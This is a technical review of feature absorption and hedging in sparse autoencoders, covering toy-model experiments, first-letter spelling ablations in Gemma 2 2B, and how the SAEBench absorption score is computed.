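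These are the weights of the fully absorbed pair in the proof ($\delta = 1$), and the SAE learned them on its own. The comparison is good evidence about the cause because only one thing differed between the two runs. The features had the same directions and rates, and the SAE had the same size and penalty, so the change can't be explained by a rare child, a shortage of latents, or overlap between features. This setup is about the easiest problem an SAE could face, and several later experiments make it harder.

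### Partial absorption

*A is for Absorption* also uses the four-feature model to test a parent whose strength varies and a child that sometimes occurs without the parent, in separate experiments. The table gives the sample activations, with feature 0 as the parent and feature 1 as the child.

| Variant | Parent's true strength | Child's true strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
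| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |
| Child occurs alone 5% of the time | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the first variant, the parent's strength has a variance of 0.1, and the activations fit the formula in the previous section with $\delta = 0.78$.

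The parent's latent is a badly misleading measure of the parent's strength. Its activation drops from 1.00 to 0.22 when the child appears, although the parent has not changed. A detector that counts any activation above zero would still catch the parent in the second and third rows, but one with a cutoff of 0.25 would miss it in all three rows that contain the child.

In the second variant, the child occurs with its parent 95% of the time, and the parent's latent loses only a third of its activation. The last row of the table shows the reconstruction error that works against absorption here. When the child occurs alone, its latent adds about 0.3 of the parent's direction to the reconstruction, even though the input doesn't contain the parent.

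Absorption disappears when the link between two features is much looser. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained an SAE on two features that were merely correlated. The second was present on 20% of the inputs that contained the first and on 10% of the others, so only 40% of its occurrences were with the first. With one latent per feature, the SAE learned both correctly. Absorption was partial at 95% co-occurrence and absent at 40%, but these experiments do not show where in between it starts.

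The last variant is the BatchTopK SAE from the previous section, which also showed clear absorption. The paper's text gives its limit as $k = 2$, but the figure caption gives $k = 12$. The text is almost certainly right, because the SAE has 12 latents to match the 12 features. A limit of 12 would let all of them fire on every input, which would not reward absorption. The researchers also say they moved from four features to 12 because an SAE doesn't learn the correct features when $k$ is too large for its size.

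### Why tied weights removed absorption

Absorption requires the parent's latent to have different encoder and decoder directions, which is impossible in a tied SAE because it uses one vector for both. Early SAEs were tied, but the design became less common after Bricken and colleagues dropped it. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up by researchers who had worked on *A is for Absorption*, reports that tying the weights removed absorption from the four-feature model.

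A calculation with one parent feature $f_1$ and one child feature $f_2$ shows why. For the parent's latent to stay inactive when the child is present, its encoder vector has to point partly away from the child, as $f_1 - \delta f_2$ does. A tied SAE uses the same vector to decode, so the latent adds a negative amount of the child to the reconstruction whenever the parent occurs alone. The child's latent then has to fire on those inputs to cancel it.

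Take $\delta = 1$, with both vectors scaled to length 1. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the activations change:

| Input | Total activation, true features | Total activation, $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 1 | 1.41 (both latents at 0.71) |
| Parent and child | 2 | 1.41 (child's latent only) |

In the toy model, where the parent appears alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, the average penalty in a tied SAE rises from 0.30 to 0.35. In an untied SAE the same change lowers the penalty, because the child's latent can stay off when the parent is alone. The change would lower the penalty in a tied SAE only if the child were present on more than 41% of the parent's inputs. Even then, the penalty would rise at first as the vectors turned away from the true features, so training that started near those features would tend to stay there.

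*Broken Latents* also tested SAEs with more latents than features, using eight latents for four independent features that were each present on 20% of inputs. In the untied SAE, two latents were unused and two represented the same feature. Another latent represented features 0 and 1 together and fired in place of their separate latents. The features had no hierarchy, so spare latents alone can produce something close to absorption. This fits Dorrell's result that a dictionary with no limit on its width has an entry for every separate direction in the data.

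The tied SAE learned the four features and left the other four latents unused. It did the same when the researchers made feature 0 the parent of features 1 and 2. *Broken Latents* attributes this to a bias towards orthogonal latents. When two tied latents interfere, the SAE can reduce the interference only by making their vectors more nearly orthogonal, whereas an untied SAE can adjust the encoder alone.

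### When there are fewer latents than features

The result did not hold when the same researchers trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They still found what looked like absorption. They suspected that the toy models had too many latents, so they built one with too few.

This model has 20 orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. From feature 0 to feature 19, the firing rate rises to 30% while the strength when active falls from 20 to 1. The SAE has only five latents, so it must omit 15 features. Omitting a feature increases the expected squared error by its firing rate times its squared strength, and this increase is largest for features 4 to 8. When the features were independent, both a tied and an untied SAE learned exactly those five.

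The researchers then made feature 12 a parent of features 5 and 7. Feature 12 is too weak to get its own latent, but features 5 and 7 each have one. In the tied SAE, these two latents each took in part of feature 12, which lowers the error because feature 12 is always present when they fire. Each also took in a negative amount of the other's feature. Without this negative part, the SAE would add the feature 12 part twice for inputs with both features.

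The negative parts also keep the two latents orthogonal. If each contains an amount $\alpha$ of feature 12, they are orthogonal when each also contains $-\alpha^2/2$ of the other's feature. The learned latents were all orthogonal, so an extra training loss that pushed latents apart would not have helped. Tying the weights biases latents towards orthogonality, but it did not prevent the mixing because mixed latents can also be orthogonal.

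*Broken Latents* uses "absorption" loosely for this. It isn't absorption in the stricter sense, because there is no latent for feature 12 that stops firing. *Feature Hedging* calls it "hedging" and attributes it to the reconstruction error instead of the sparsity penalty.

The simplest case has a parent, a child and a single latent. Suppose that the latent reads and writes the same unit vector, $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$. With no sparsity penalty, the vector with the lowest reconstruction error satisfies

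$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

where $p_{10}$ is the probability of the parent alone and $p_{11}$ that of both. The best latent is therefore never the parent's own direction unless the child never occurs. At rates of 20% and 5%, the child's component should be 0.24 times the parent's. *Feature Hedging* trained an untied SAE with one latent at these rates and found about a quarter, in both the encoder and the decoder. A stronger L1 penalty did not correct it. The child never occurs alone, so including it in the latent never makes the latent fire on more inputs.

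Absorption adds a negative component of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder direction and leaves its decoder direction unchanged, whereas hedging adds a positive component to both. Hedging requires only that the features be correlated, and it worsens as the SAE gets narrower, while absorption worsens as it gets wider. Narrowing an SAE to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging. This tradeoff affects Matryoshka SAEs, which nest narrow SAEs inside wider ones.

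*Feature Hedging* tested for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, subtracted the movement along 64 random directions, and compared the result with that of a copy trained on the same text without the extra latents. Absorption would have changed only the old encoder directions, so a change in the decoder points to hedging. On Gemma 2 2B, they found hedging at every width from 128 to 65,536, and far more at 4,096 and below.

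This suggests that even the widest of these SAEs had fewer latents than there were features, which supports the explanation that *Broken Latents* gives for the failure of tied weights on the same model. But *Broken Latents* gives no measurements for its tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so they may have had hedging alone or both hedging and strict absorption.

The researchers also tried to repair the mixed latents. In the five-latent model, a clean latent's activation distribution has one peak. A mixed latent's has four, because the latent fires strongly on its main feature and weakly when only feature 12 is present, and the negative part splits each of these levels in two. They added a loss that pushes a latent's vector to be orthogonal to any input on which the latent's activation is below 70% of its recent maximum. With this loss, phased in after 50 million samples, the tied SAE recovered features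 4 to 8 despite the hierarchy.

The repair worked less well when the parent was feature 6, the feature whose omission increases the loss most. The new loss removed the mixing, and the SAE learned clean latents for features 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, but it learned no latent for feature 6. A run with slight superposition, in which the 20 features shared 19 dimensions, gave roughly the same result. The method has not worked well on language models, where the researchers suspect that the peaks overlap.

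### An SAE that recovers almost nothing

These toy models all have at most 20 features, with little or no overlap. Plascencia's phase-diagram study, whose main result appeared in the previous section, has 256 features in 64 dimensions. The features have random directions, so they overlap, and each feature that isn't a child is present on one input in 32. A proportion $\gamma$ of 128 possible pairs are parent and child, and Plascencia varied $\gamma$, the L1 coefficient and the number of latents (128, 256 or 512). The design comes from Levine's research agenda, and its purpose is to find where on this grid SAEs recover the features and where they merge them.

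Plascencia found neither outcome anywhere. Nesting made little difference. With 256 latents and the strongest penalty, the typical cosine between a feature and its closest latent was 0.58 when no pairs were nested, 0.58 when half were, and 0.47 when all were. At a setting with half the pairs nested, doubling the length of training changed this cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Adding latents helped more than any change in nesting, but even the best settings on the full grid recovered fewer than 5% of the features.

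It is hard to conclude that this result undermines the earlier toy results, because the SAE failed to recover the features even at $\gamma = 0$, where there is no hierarchy. In the four-feature model, the SAE recovered all the features when they were independent, so the change under hierarchy had a clear cause. Plascencia's SAEs have almost no accurate latents that a hierarchy could degrade.

The design also makes absorption hard to detect. A nested child is present on one input in 1,024, so raising $\gamma$ makes children rarer as well as nested. Plascencia acknowledges that the study cannot separate the two effects. The L1 saving from absorption is proportional to how often parent and child occur together, which happens about fifty times less often here than in the four-feature model.

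Plascencia also draws feature strengths independently between 1 and 2, so a parent can be half as strong as its child. In that case, the best $\delta$ in the two-feature calculation is only a little above 0.5, and the test counts directions as merged only when $\delta$ is at least about 0.48. The test would not have counted a run that fell slightly short of the best solution as a merge.

The problem is also harder than it needs to be to imitate a language model, because the features overlap more. For 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, the average feature has a cosine of between 0.35 and 0.4 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use data in which this figure is 0.15 for *SynthSAEBench*, a synthetic benchmark for SAEs, and estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much. Plascencia's trained SAEs were also far from sparse.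 At the strongest penalty with no nesting, about 120 of their 256 latents were active on a typical input that contained eight features, so saving one latent per parent-child pair would make little difference.

So the study is compatible with the claim that hierarchy can cause absorption. Its SAEs had close to zero reconstruction error, which undermines the assumption that an SAE that reconstructs its inputs well must have found the features. Plascencia notes that other toy studies generally find latents aligned with features under favourable conditions. He lists possible reasons for the difference, including the number of features present at once, the plain L1 design with no restarting of unused latents, and his strict definitions.

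Tests of other predictions have gone better. Zhang and colleagues calculated a boundary for the reverse process, in which a parent's direction replaces its children's, and tested it by training TopK SAEs on synthetic hierarchies. The results were close to the boundary in 12 of 16 settings but clearly off for families of 16 children.

### How far synthetic data can be made realistic

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most synthetic experiments are too small, and too different from one another, to compare SAE designs. Their own data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with four children per parent and three levels below the root. Siblings never occur together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. Features range from common to very rare, and the average input contains 34 of them.

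They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they think every language model SAE has fewer latents than the unknown number of features in the model. Both hedging and absorption can therefore occur. They tested five SAE designs, including L1, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and none recovered the features perfectly. As in language models, a lower L0 gave latents with higher precision and lower recall, which is the pattern absorption would produce. But the benchmark scores each latent by how well it matches its closest feature, and these scores do not distinguish latents damaged by absorption from latents damaged by hedging.

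Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound. Each feature in it is a fixed direction and activations are sums of features, which matches the assumptions behind SAEs. An SAE that fails on the benchmark is therefore unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds could still fail on a language model, because nobody has shown that all of a model's features behave this way.

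The same limit applies to any estimate of how common absorption is. This benchmark places two-thirds of its features in strict hierarchies by design, and in Plascencia's grid the proportion runs from none to all. In the toy runs, the outcome depends on how often a child occurs without its parent, how much the parent's strength varies, and how many latents there are for each feature. Nobody knows these numbers for a language model. The parent's latent lost all of its activation when the child never occurred without the parent, but a third when the child did so 5% of the time.

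## Ablation tests in language models with first-letter spelling

Researchers do not choose a language model's features, so a latent that stays at zero is suspicious only if other evidence shows that the feature was present. Chanin and colleagues therefore studied how Gemma 2 2B identifies the first letters of words, a task with easily checked answers. They used probes to confirm that the model had represented the letter, and ablation to find which latent the model's answer depended on.

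### Why first letters make a good test

A word's spelling determines its first letter, so the labels are unambiguous and take no effort to produce. By contrast, when Anthropic's researchers checked whether a brain science latent had missed a passage, they first had to judge what the passage was about.

The model also has to learn which letter a token starts with, because it receives each token as a number in its vocabulary, with no information about spelling. Chanin and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%, so memorising a list of S words would not help a probe on the test words. A probe can succeed on those only if the model represents "starts with S" in much the same way across words.

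The hierarchy has no exceptions either, which is the case in which an L1 penalty of any strength rewards full absorption.

The prompt consists of a few worked examples and a question. For instance, a two-example prompt states that "tartan" has the first letter T and "mirth" the first letter M, then ends with "dog has the first letter:", and the next token should be D. Every word is a single token made of English letters, with or without a leading space. Given ten examples, Gemma 2 2B identified first letters well for tokens of all lengths, although it got worse at spelling out whole tokens as they got longer. So when a first-letter latent fails to fire, it is probably not because the model can't identify the letter.

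The researchers recorded the residual stream activation at the word's own token ("dog" in this prompt). The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. They trained 26 logistic regression probes on these activations, one per letter. They used the residual stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind released in August 2024.

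To find the latent for each letter, the researchers chose the one whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Usually one latent stood out, occasionally two. Picking the latent with a $k$-sparse probe at $k=1$ gave nearly identical results. No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did, and the researchers attribute this gap partly to absorption.

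For the ablations they needed a single number that measures how strongly the model prefers the right letter. They used

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where $g_l$ is the model's logit for the letter $l$, meaning its score for that letter before it converts scores into probabilities, and $y$ is the correct letter. If ablating a latent lowers $m$ by 1, the probability of the correct letter relative to a typical wrong one falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. An ablation that moved all 26 logits by the same amount would leave $m$ unchanged.

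An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so replacing the real activation with it could change the model's answer even without ablation. The researchers therefore added the reconstruction error back in, which leaves the model's computation unchanged until they set a latent to zero.

### The word "short"

In the layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt containing several S words, it fires on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the information was available.

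Latent 1085 instead fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds about as much of the probe direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 normally would.

Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, so the part perpendicular to the probe is about eight times as long as the part along it. Most of what the latent writes is presumably about the meaning and use of "short". In the two-feature proof, where parent and child contributed equally, the absorbing latent's cosine with the parent was 0.71. When the child has much more content of its own, full absorption leaves a much smaller trace in the decoder direction, which could be easy to miss in a list of cosines.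 A cosine of 0.12 is still far above chance, because two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of around 0.02.

The researchers then ablated the latents active on "short". Ablating latent 1085 had a far larger effect on $m$ than ablating any other. Ablating latent 6510 could have no effect, since its activation on that token was already zero.

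This result alone leaves an obvious doubt. Latent 1085 writes a large vector that is mostly about the word "short", and deleting it might leave the model unsure which word the question is about. To test this, the researchers ran the ablation again but spared the S component. With $p$ for the probe direction scaled to length 1, and $d$ for the latent's decoder direction, they computed

$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p$$

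and removed $h\,d'$ from the activation instead of $h\,d$, where $h$ is the latent's activation. This takes away everything that latent 1085 writes except its contribution along the probe direction. The latent no longer had a significant effect on the answer.

The comparison is convincing because the two ablations are almost the same size. The S component accounts for $0.12^2$, or about 1.4%, of the squared length of $d$, and the second ablation removed the other 98.6% without noticeably harming the spelling answer. If the first ablation had worked by damaging the representation of "short" in general, the second should have harmed the answer nearly as much.

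### From one word to an absorption rate

"Short" is one word in one SAE. To count such cases across hundreds of words and many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a procedure, which they run separately for each letter:

1. Train $k$-sparse probes on the SAE's latents with $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Start with the single best latent, and keep adding the next one for as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03. These are the letter's main latents.
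2. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is at zero. If there are more than 200, draw 200 at random.
3. On each of these words, estimate the ablation effect of the SAE's latents on $m$.
4. Take the latent whose removal lowers $m$ the most. Count the word as an absorption if that latent's cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025 and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
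5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the S probe gets 1,000 test words right and the main latents are zero on 300 of them. The procedure samples 200 of the 300. If 40 of those pass the test in step 4, an estimated 60 of the 300 are absorptions, and the absorption rate is 6%. The other 240 misses don't count because no single latent clearly replaced the main latents on those words.

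Running the model again for each latent on each word would make step 3 slow, so the researchers used integrated gradients, an approximation that sums the gradient of $m$ along a path from a baseline to the actual activations.

Step 1 keeps feature splitting from being counted as a miss. In the layer 0 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with lowercase l and latent 7657 on tokens starting with uppercase L. Going from one latent to two raises the F1 score for L by about 0.08, and each latent after that adds less than 0.01. For N, no latent after the first adds as much as 0.01. The procedure therefore treats both L latents as main latents, so a lowercase word on which only latent 7112 fires doesn't count as a miss.

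Chanin and colleagues chose all three thresholds by looking at examples and picking a round value near the middle of the range that seemed to work. For the F1 jump, they consider 0.01 to 0.05 reasonable. For the cosine, they accept nearly any value between 0 and 0.05, because most absorbing latents they found were between 0.05 and 0.15. For the lead over the second-ranked latent, they accept 0.5 to 3.0. In a typical case, the absorbing latent had an effect above 6 and every other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

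The cosine threshold alone is weak evidence of absorption. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe about one time in nine, so if 59 latents are active on a word, around seven could pass by chance. The researchers describe the threshold as a quick filter to reduce the number of ablations they run, and the evidence for absorption comes from the ablation effect.

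To check whether the definition of $m$ matters, they tried subtracting the highest wrong logit instead of the average, which also detects when the model switches confidently to one wrong letter. On layers 0 to 3, the two versions gave almost the same curves, with slightly lower rates for the version with the average.

The resulting rate is probably an underestimate, as the researchers say. If two latents share the letter, neither may lead by 1.0, and the word doesn't count. A word also never reaches step 2 if the main latent fires even at a tenth of its usual strength, so the procedure misses all partial absorption. The synthetic experiments produced partial absorption whenever the parent's strength varied or the child sometimes occurred alone, and the strength of the S component surely varies between words. Step 1 can also hide absorption by counting a child's latent as a split, as in the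 earlier India example.

The procedure can overcount in one way. It doesn't repeat the test with $d'$ on each word, so a latent whose cosine with the probe direction is 0.03 could pass even if its effect on the answer had nothing to do with that direction. This is probably rare, since typical absorbing latents have cosines of 0.05 or higher, and the omissions are likely to outweigh it.

### How the rate varies

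The absorption rate is higher in the SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher in sparser SAEs. Both trends agree with the calculations for two features, although the width trend comes from only two widths.

*Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (2026), a self-published audit and independent replication by Jakub Dvořák, measured first-letter absorption in the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents at layer 12. The mean rate was 0.032. It was 0.127, or about one word in eight, in a sparse SAE with an L0 of 22, and 0.010 in a denser one with an L0 of 445. The post doesn't specify which of the two metrics it examines produced these figures, so they are better evidence that absorption is higher in sparser SAEs than they are for the exact rates.

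On this evidence, a higher L0 seems to reduce absorption, but the first-letter latents in denser SAEs fire on many wrong words as well as more of the right ones. An L0 of 445 also means that several hundred latents are active on a typical token, which would make the decomposition hard for a person to interpret.

Chanin and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the absorption rate across layers 0 to 17. The rate varied widely between letters, and the letters with the highest rates differed from one SAE to the next. This makes absorption harder to tune away, because a width and L0 that work well for S may work badly for another letter. A low average rate for an SAE also doesn't guarantee that any particular latent is reliable.

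The Gemma Scope SAEs share a model family, a training recipe and the JumpReLU activation, so these results might have been specific to them. To check, the researchers trained their own SAEs on two smaller open models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B. They trained L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of each model, using 500 million tokens, and also trained TopK SAEs on Llama.

| Model | L0 of the L1 SAEs | Share of variance explained |
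|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 25 to 50 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27 to 110 | 0.74 to 0.89 |

Absorption appeared in both models and with both kinds of SAE, which answers the researchers' question of whether it happens outside JumpReLU SAEs. They trained too few SAEs to say which design has the least absorption. The L1 SAEs also differ in L0 by up to a factor of four, and L0 alone strongly affects the absorption rate.

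Absorption rates are also hard to compare between models. The ablation effect measures how much a latent contributes to the model's answer, so when a model does the task badly, there is less contribution for ablation to remove. Dvořák showed this by making the same task harder, with fewer worked examples or with corrupted ones. With the SAE unchanged, the absorption rate measured by ablation rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as the model's accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.97. If Qwen2 0.5B is worse at naming first letters than Gemma 2 2B, its measured absorption rate will be lower for that reason alone.

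### Editing the model's answer

If the model relies on the first-letter latents, changing their activations should change the letter it predicts. Chanin and colleagues tested this on layers 0 to 9. For each word, they set the latent for the true letter to zero. They then picked another letter at random and set its latent to its average activation on words that start with that letter. The edit is more successful the more it lowers the probability of the true letter and raises that of the new one.

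Edits with the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, substantially replaced the true letter with the new one. Editing worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. These SAEs also had the letter latents with the highest F1 scores. The edit changed the answer completely for some words and had no effect on others, which the averages do not show. Success also depended on the true letter and the new one.

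Absorption would explain at least some of the failures. On "short", latent 6510 is already at zero, so setting it to zero does nothing. Latent 1085 still writes the S component, and the edit only adds a second letter's component alongside it. The advantage of the narrower SAEs is also consistent with this, since they have fewer word latents that could write a letter component.

However, the researchers don't show that the words that resisted editing are the ones with absorbed letters, and the resistance could have other causes. The reconstruction error might contain part of the letter's representation, which editing the latents wouldn't change. The average activation might also be too weak for words whose original letter the model represents strongly. A direct test would compare edit success on words that pass step 4 with success on words where the main latent fires normally. If absorption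 is the cause, zeroing the absorbing latent's S component should make the resistant words editable.

### Why the method stops working after layer 17

Information about the first letter of "dog" starts out at the token "dog", but the model gives its answer at the end of the prompt, so attention heads have to move the information there. Ablating at the position of "dog" in layers after this move is too late to affect the answer, because the final position already has the letter.

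Chanin and colleagues used patching to find which position in the prompt matters at each layer. They swapped the activation at one position and layer for one from another run and checked how the answer changed. On a sample prompt, the position that mattered shifted from the word to the end of the prompt at around layer 18. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so the absorption rate is not meaningful for the last third of the model.

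The SAEs for those layers may well have as much absorption as the others. They train on activations at every token, including the word itself, and the sparsity penalty favors activating fewer latents whether or not the model will use the letter again. The researchers believe that absorption continues in those layers but that ablation cannot establish it.

The cutoff may also make earlier layers harder to compare. If some attention heads copy the letter before layer 18, ablating a latent at layer 15 removes only the letter information that hasn't yet reached the final position. The ablation would then have a smaller effect on $m$, and fewer words would pass the fixed threshold of 1.0. Absorption could therefore increase somewhat with depth even if the measured curve is flat from layer 0 to layer 17.

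The original absorption metric relies on ablation and works only in early and middle layers. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues instead measured how much of the probe direction each latent contributes. This works at every layer, but it doesn't provide evidence that the model uses what the latent writes.

### What ablation adds to a matching direction

Latent 1085 contains some of the S direction and latent 6510 doesn't fire, which together look like absorption. To claim absorption from cosine similarities alone, Chanin and colleagues would have had to assume that the S direction in latent 1085 has the same effect as the S direction in latent 6510.

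*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAEs on synthetic data, explains that even when every learned decoder direction matches a true feature, the match is only a correlation. The encoder may never activate the latent when the feature is present, as happens with an absorbed parent's latent on its child's inputs. If researchers take the absolute value of the cosine similarity, as is common, they also can't distinguish a latent that writes a feature from one that writes its exact opposite.

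The audit therefore adds two interventions. The first uses inputs with a single feature, sets the matching latent to zero, and divides the drop in that feature by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means the ablation changed its target about as much as it changed the other features on average. The second forces the latent on when the feature is absent and measures how much the feature rises in the output. Chanin and colleagues' two ablations of latent 1085 serve a similar purpose to the ratio because they separate the effect on the letter from the effect of removing a large vector. Their editing test resembles the second intervention, but they ran it on the main latents, not the absorbing ones.

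Probes can also mislead for reasons unrelated to geometry, such as which tokens they read. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the importance a probe assigns to a latent with the measured effect of ablating it, in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. The probe reads only the final token. Among 548 cases where setting a latent to zero had a non-negligible effect, 213 involved a latent that never fires at the final token, so the probe gave it no weight. The probe missed a far smaller proportion of effects in Llama than in the other models.

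The first-letter experiments avoid this mismatch up to layer 17 because the probe, the latents and the ablation all concern the same token. After layer 17 the reverse mismatch occurs, because a probe could still detect the letter at the word's position but the model's answer would no longer depend on the information there.

Ablation gives evidence that the model's answer depends on what latent 1085 writes, but it cannot show that latent 6510 should have fired. That requires the label, which comes from the word's spelling, and the probe, which shows that "short" shares a direction with the other S words. For a concept without reliable labels, ablation could not confirm absorption.

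### How far one spelling task generalises

First-letter spelling is an unusually clean hierarchy, because every qualifying token has exactly one of 26 parents and never occurs without it. Chanin and colleagues found mostly single-word children, because a latent for one word is the easiest kind to recognise as an absorber. The child of a concept such as Asia may be a country, a cuisine or a historical period, and may sometimes occur without the parent. The toy experiments suggest that such exceptions reduce absorption, so the first-letter rates aren't a reliable estimate of the rate across a whole dictionary. They could be too high for loosely linked concepts and too low for concepts where partial absorption is usual.

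The procedure also needs a question with a known right answer that the model reliably gives in one token. Chanin and colleagues worry most about latents that miss cases of concepts such as bias or deception, which rarely meet these conditions. Dvořák was able to run the ablation test on whether a word has a capital letter and found no absorption in any of 727 candidate words in Gemma 2 2B, so results for one property of a word may not carry over to another.

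Later papers test a wider range of SAEs, but mostly on the same first-letter task. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical design, measures absorption and splitting with first-letter classification and the same 0.03 jump in F1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the task to SAEs for GPT-2, averaging over the letters whose probes reach an F1 above 0.6, and also adds a test on families of concepts. Because these papers share a task, agreement between them is weak evidence that the task is representative.

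The models are also small, with the original experiments going no larger than Gemma 2 2B. Dvořák found an ablation rate of 0.045 for spelling at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, so absorption does occur in at least one larger model. Larger models presumably represent more features, and their SAEs often have far more than 65,000 latents. The trend with width suggests more absorption in these SAEs, but it is based on only two widths on a single model.

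## Benchmark scores for absorption across dictionaries

The ablation test gives strong evidence about individual words, but it is poorly suited to comparing whole SAEs because it stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B and misses partial and shared absorption. In an appendix to *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues described ways to relax the test. Karvonen and colleagues used the same ideas for the absorption score in SAEBench, and they trained more than 200 SAEs to compare using that score and the suite's other tests.

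### Replacing ablation with the probe direction

The main change is to measure what a latent writes instead of what happens when someone removes it. Let $x$ be the activation vector and $p$ the probe direction, scaled to length 1. Then $x \cdot p$ is the amount of the letter's direction in the activation. A latent with activation $h_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $h_i\, d_i \cdot p$ to that amount, so its share is

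$$c_i = \frac{h_i\, d_i \cdot p}{x \cdot p}$$

Chanin and colleagues suggest counting a latent as absorbing if its share exceeds a threshold $\tau_c$. This test needs neither a prompt nor a model answer, so it works at every layer and runs much faster than ablation.

They add two further options. The first lets several latents pass the threshold together if the $N$ largest shares add up to more than $\tau_c$. The second lets the main latents stay on if their shares add up to no more than a second threshold, $\tau_m$. The original absorption rate corresponds to $\tau_m = 0$, where the main latents must be off.

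Chanin and colleagues kept the strict version to establish that absorption exists, but they don't consider either version better for every purpose. Allowing weak main latents gives a better idea of how much absorption an SAE has overall. Requiring the main latents not to fire at all is more relevant to someone who wants to use a latent as a classifier, since a latent that fires weakly can still detect the concept.

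### How SAEBench computes the score

Karvonen and colleagues adopted all three changes because they found that, in some SAEs, most cases of absorption were partial, shared among several latents, or both.

They train first-letter probes on 80% of the English-letter tokens in the model's vocabulary and find each letter's main latents as before, with at most ten latents in the sparse probe. On the remaining tokens, they compute the main latents' contribution $M$ and the other latents' contribution $A$:

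$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} h_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} h_i\, d_i \cdot p$$

A token shows absorption if it meets three conditions:

1. The probe classifies its first letter correctly.
2. The main latents contribute less of the probe direction than the activation contains, so $M < x \cdot p$.
3. The other latents make up a large enough share, so $A / (x \cdot p) \ge \tau_{pa}$.

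Only latents with a positive contribution and a cosine with the probe of at least $\tau_{ps}$ can count towards $A$, and only the $A_{\max}$ largest of them do. The token's score is then

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

and any token that fails a condition scores 0. The SAE's absorption score is the mean over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The toy experiment in which the parent's strength varied shows how this differs from the absorption rate. The child's latent fired at about 1.27, and its decoder direction has length 1 and points along $f_2 + 0.78 f_1$. It therefore contributes $1.27 \times 0.78 / 1.27 = 0.78$ of the parent's direction. Using $f_1$ as the probe direction gives these scores:

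| Parent's strength | Main latent's contribution | Child latent's contribution | Absorption score | Counted if the main latent must be silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.78 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.87 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | Yes |

In the first two rows, the child's latent supplies most of the parent's direction, but a rule that counts absorption only when the main latent is inactive would miss both cases. The score also includes absorption split among several latents. If the main latent contributed 0.40 and two others contributed 0.35 and 0.25, the score would be 0.60, but it's possible that neither of the other two would lead by enough to pass the ablation test.

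The score measures only missing activity on inputs that contain the parent. It therefore excludes an error from the toy experiment where the child sometimes occurred alone, in which the child's latent also added about 0.3 of the parent's direction to inputs without the parent. The score also excludes words that start with other letters, so a latent that fired strongly on every token could have no absorption and still be useless as a detector. According to *Feature Hedging*, the benchmark's absorption run also reports how well the best single latent classifies first letters, which helps identify such latents.

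### What the published settings count

SAEBench's published settings are $\tau_{pa} = 0$, $\tau_{ps} = -1$ and $A_{\max}$ equal to the number of latents in the SAE. No cosine is below $-1$, so the cosine filter removes nothing. A share of 0 satisfies the third condition, and any number of latents can absorb. In effect, $A$ is the sum of all positive contributions from active latents outside the main set.

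This makes the score sensitive to misses unrelated to absorption. Suppose the main latent does not fire because its threshold is too high, and an unrelated latent contributes 0.02 when the activation's component along the letter's direction is 1.00. Then $M = 0$ and $A = 0.02$, so the score is 1, although the SAE has lost 98% of that component.

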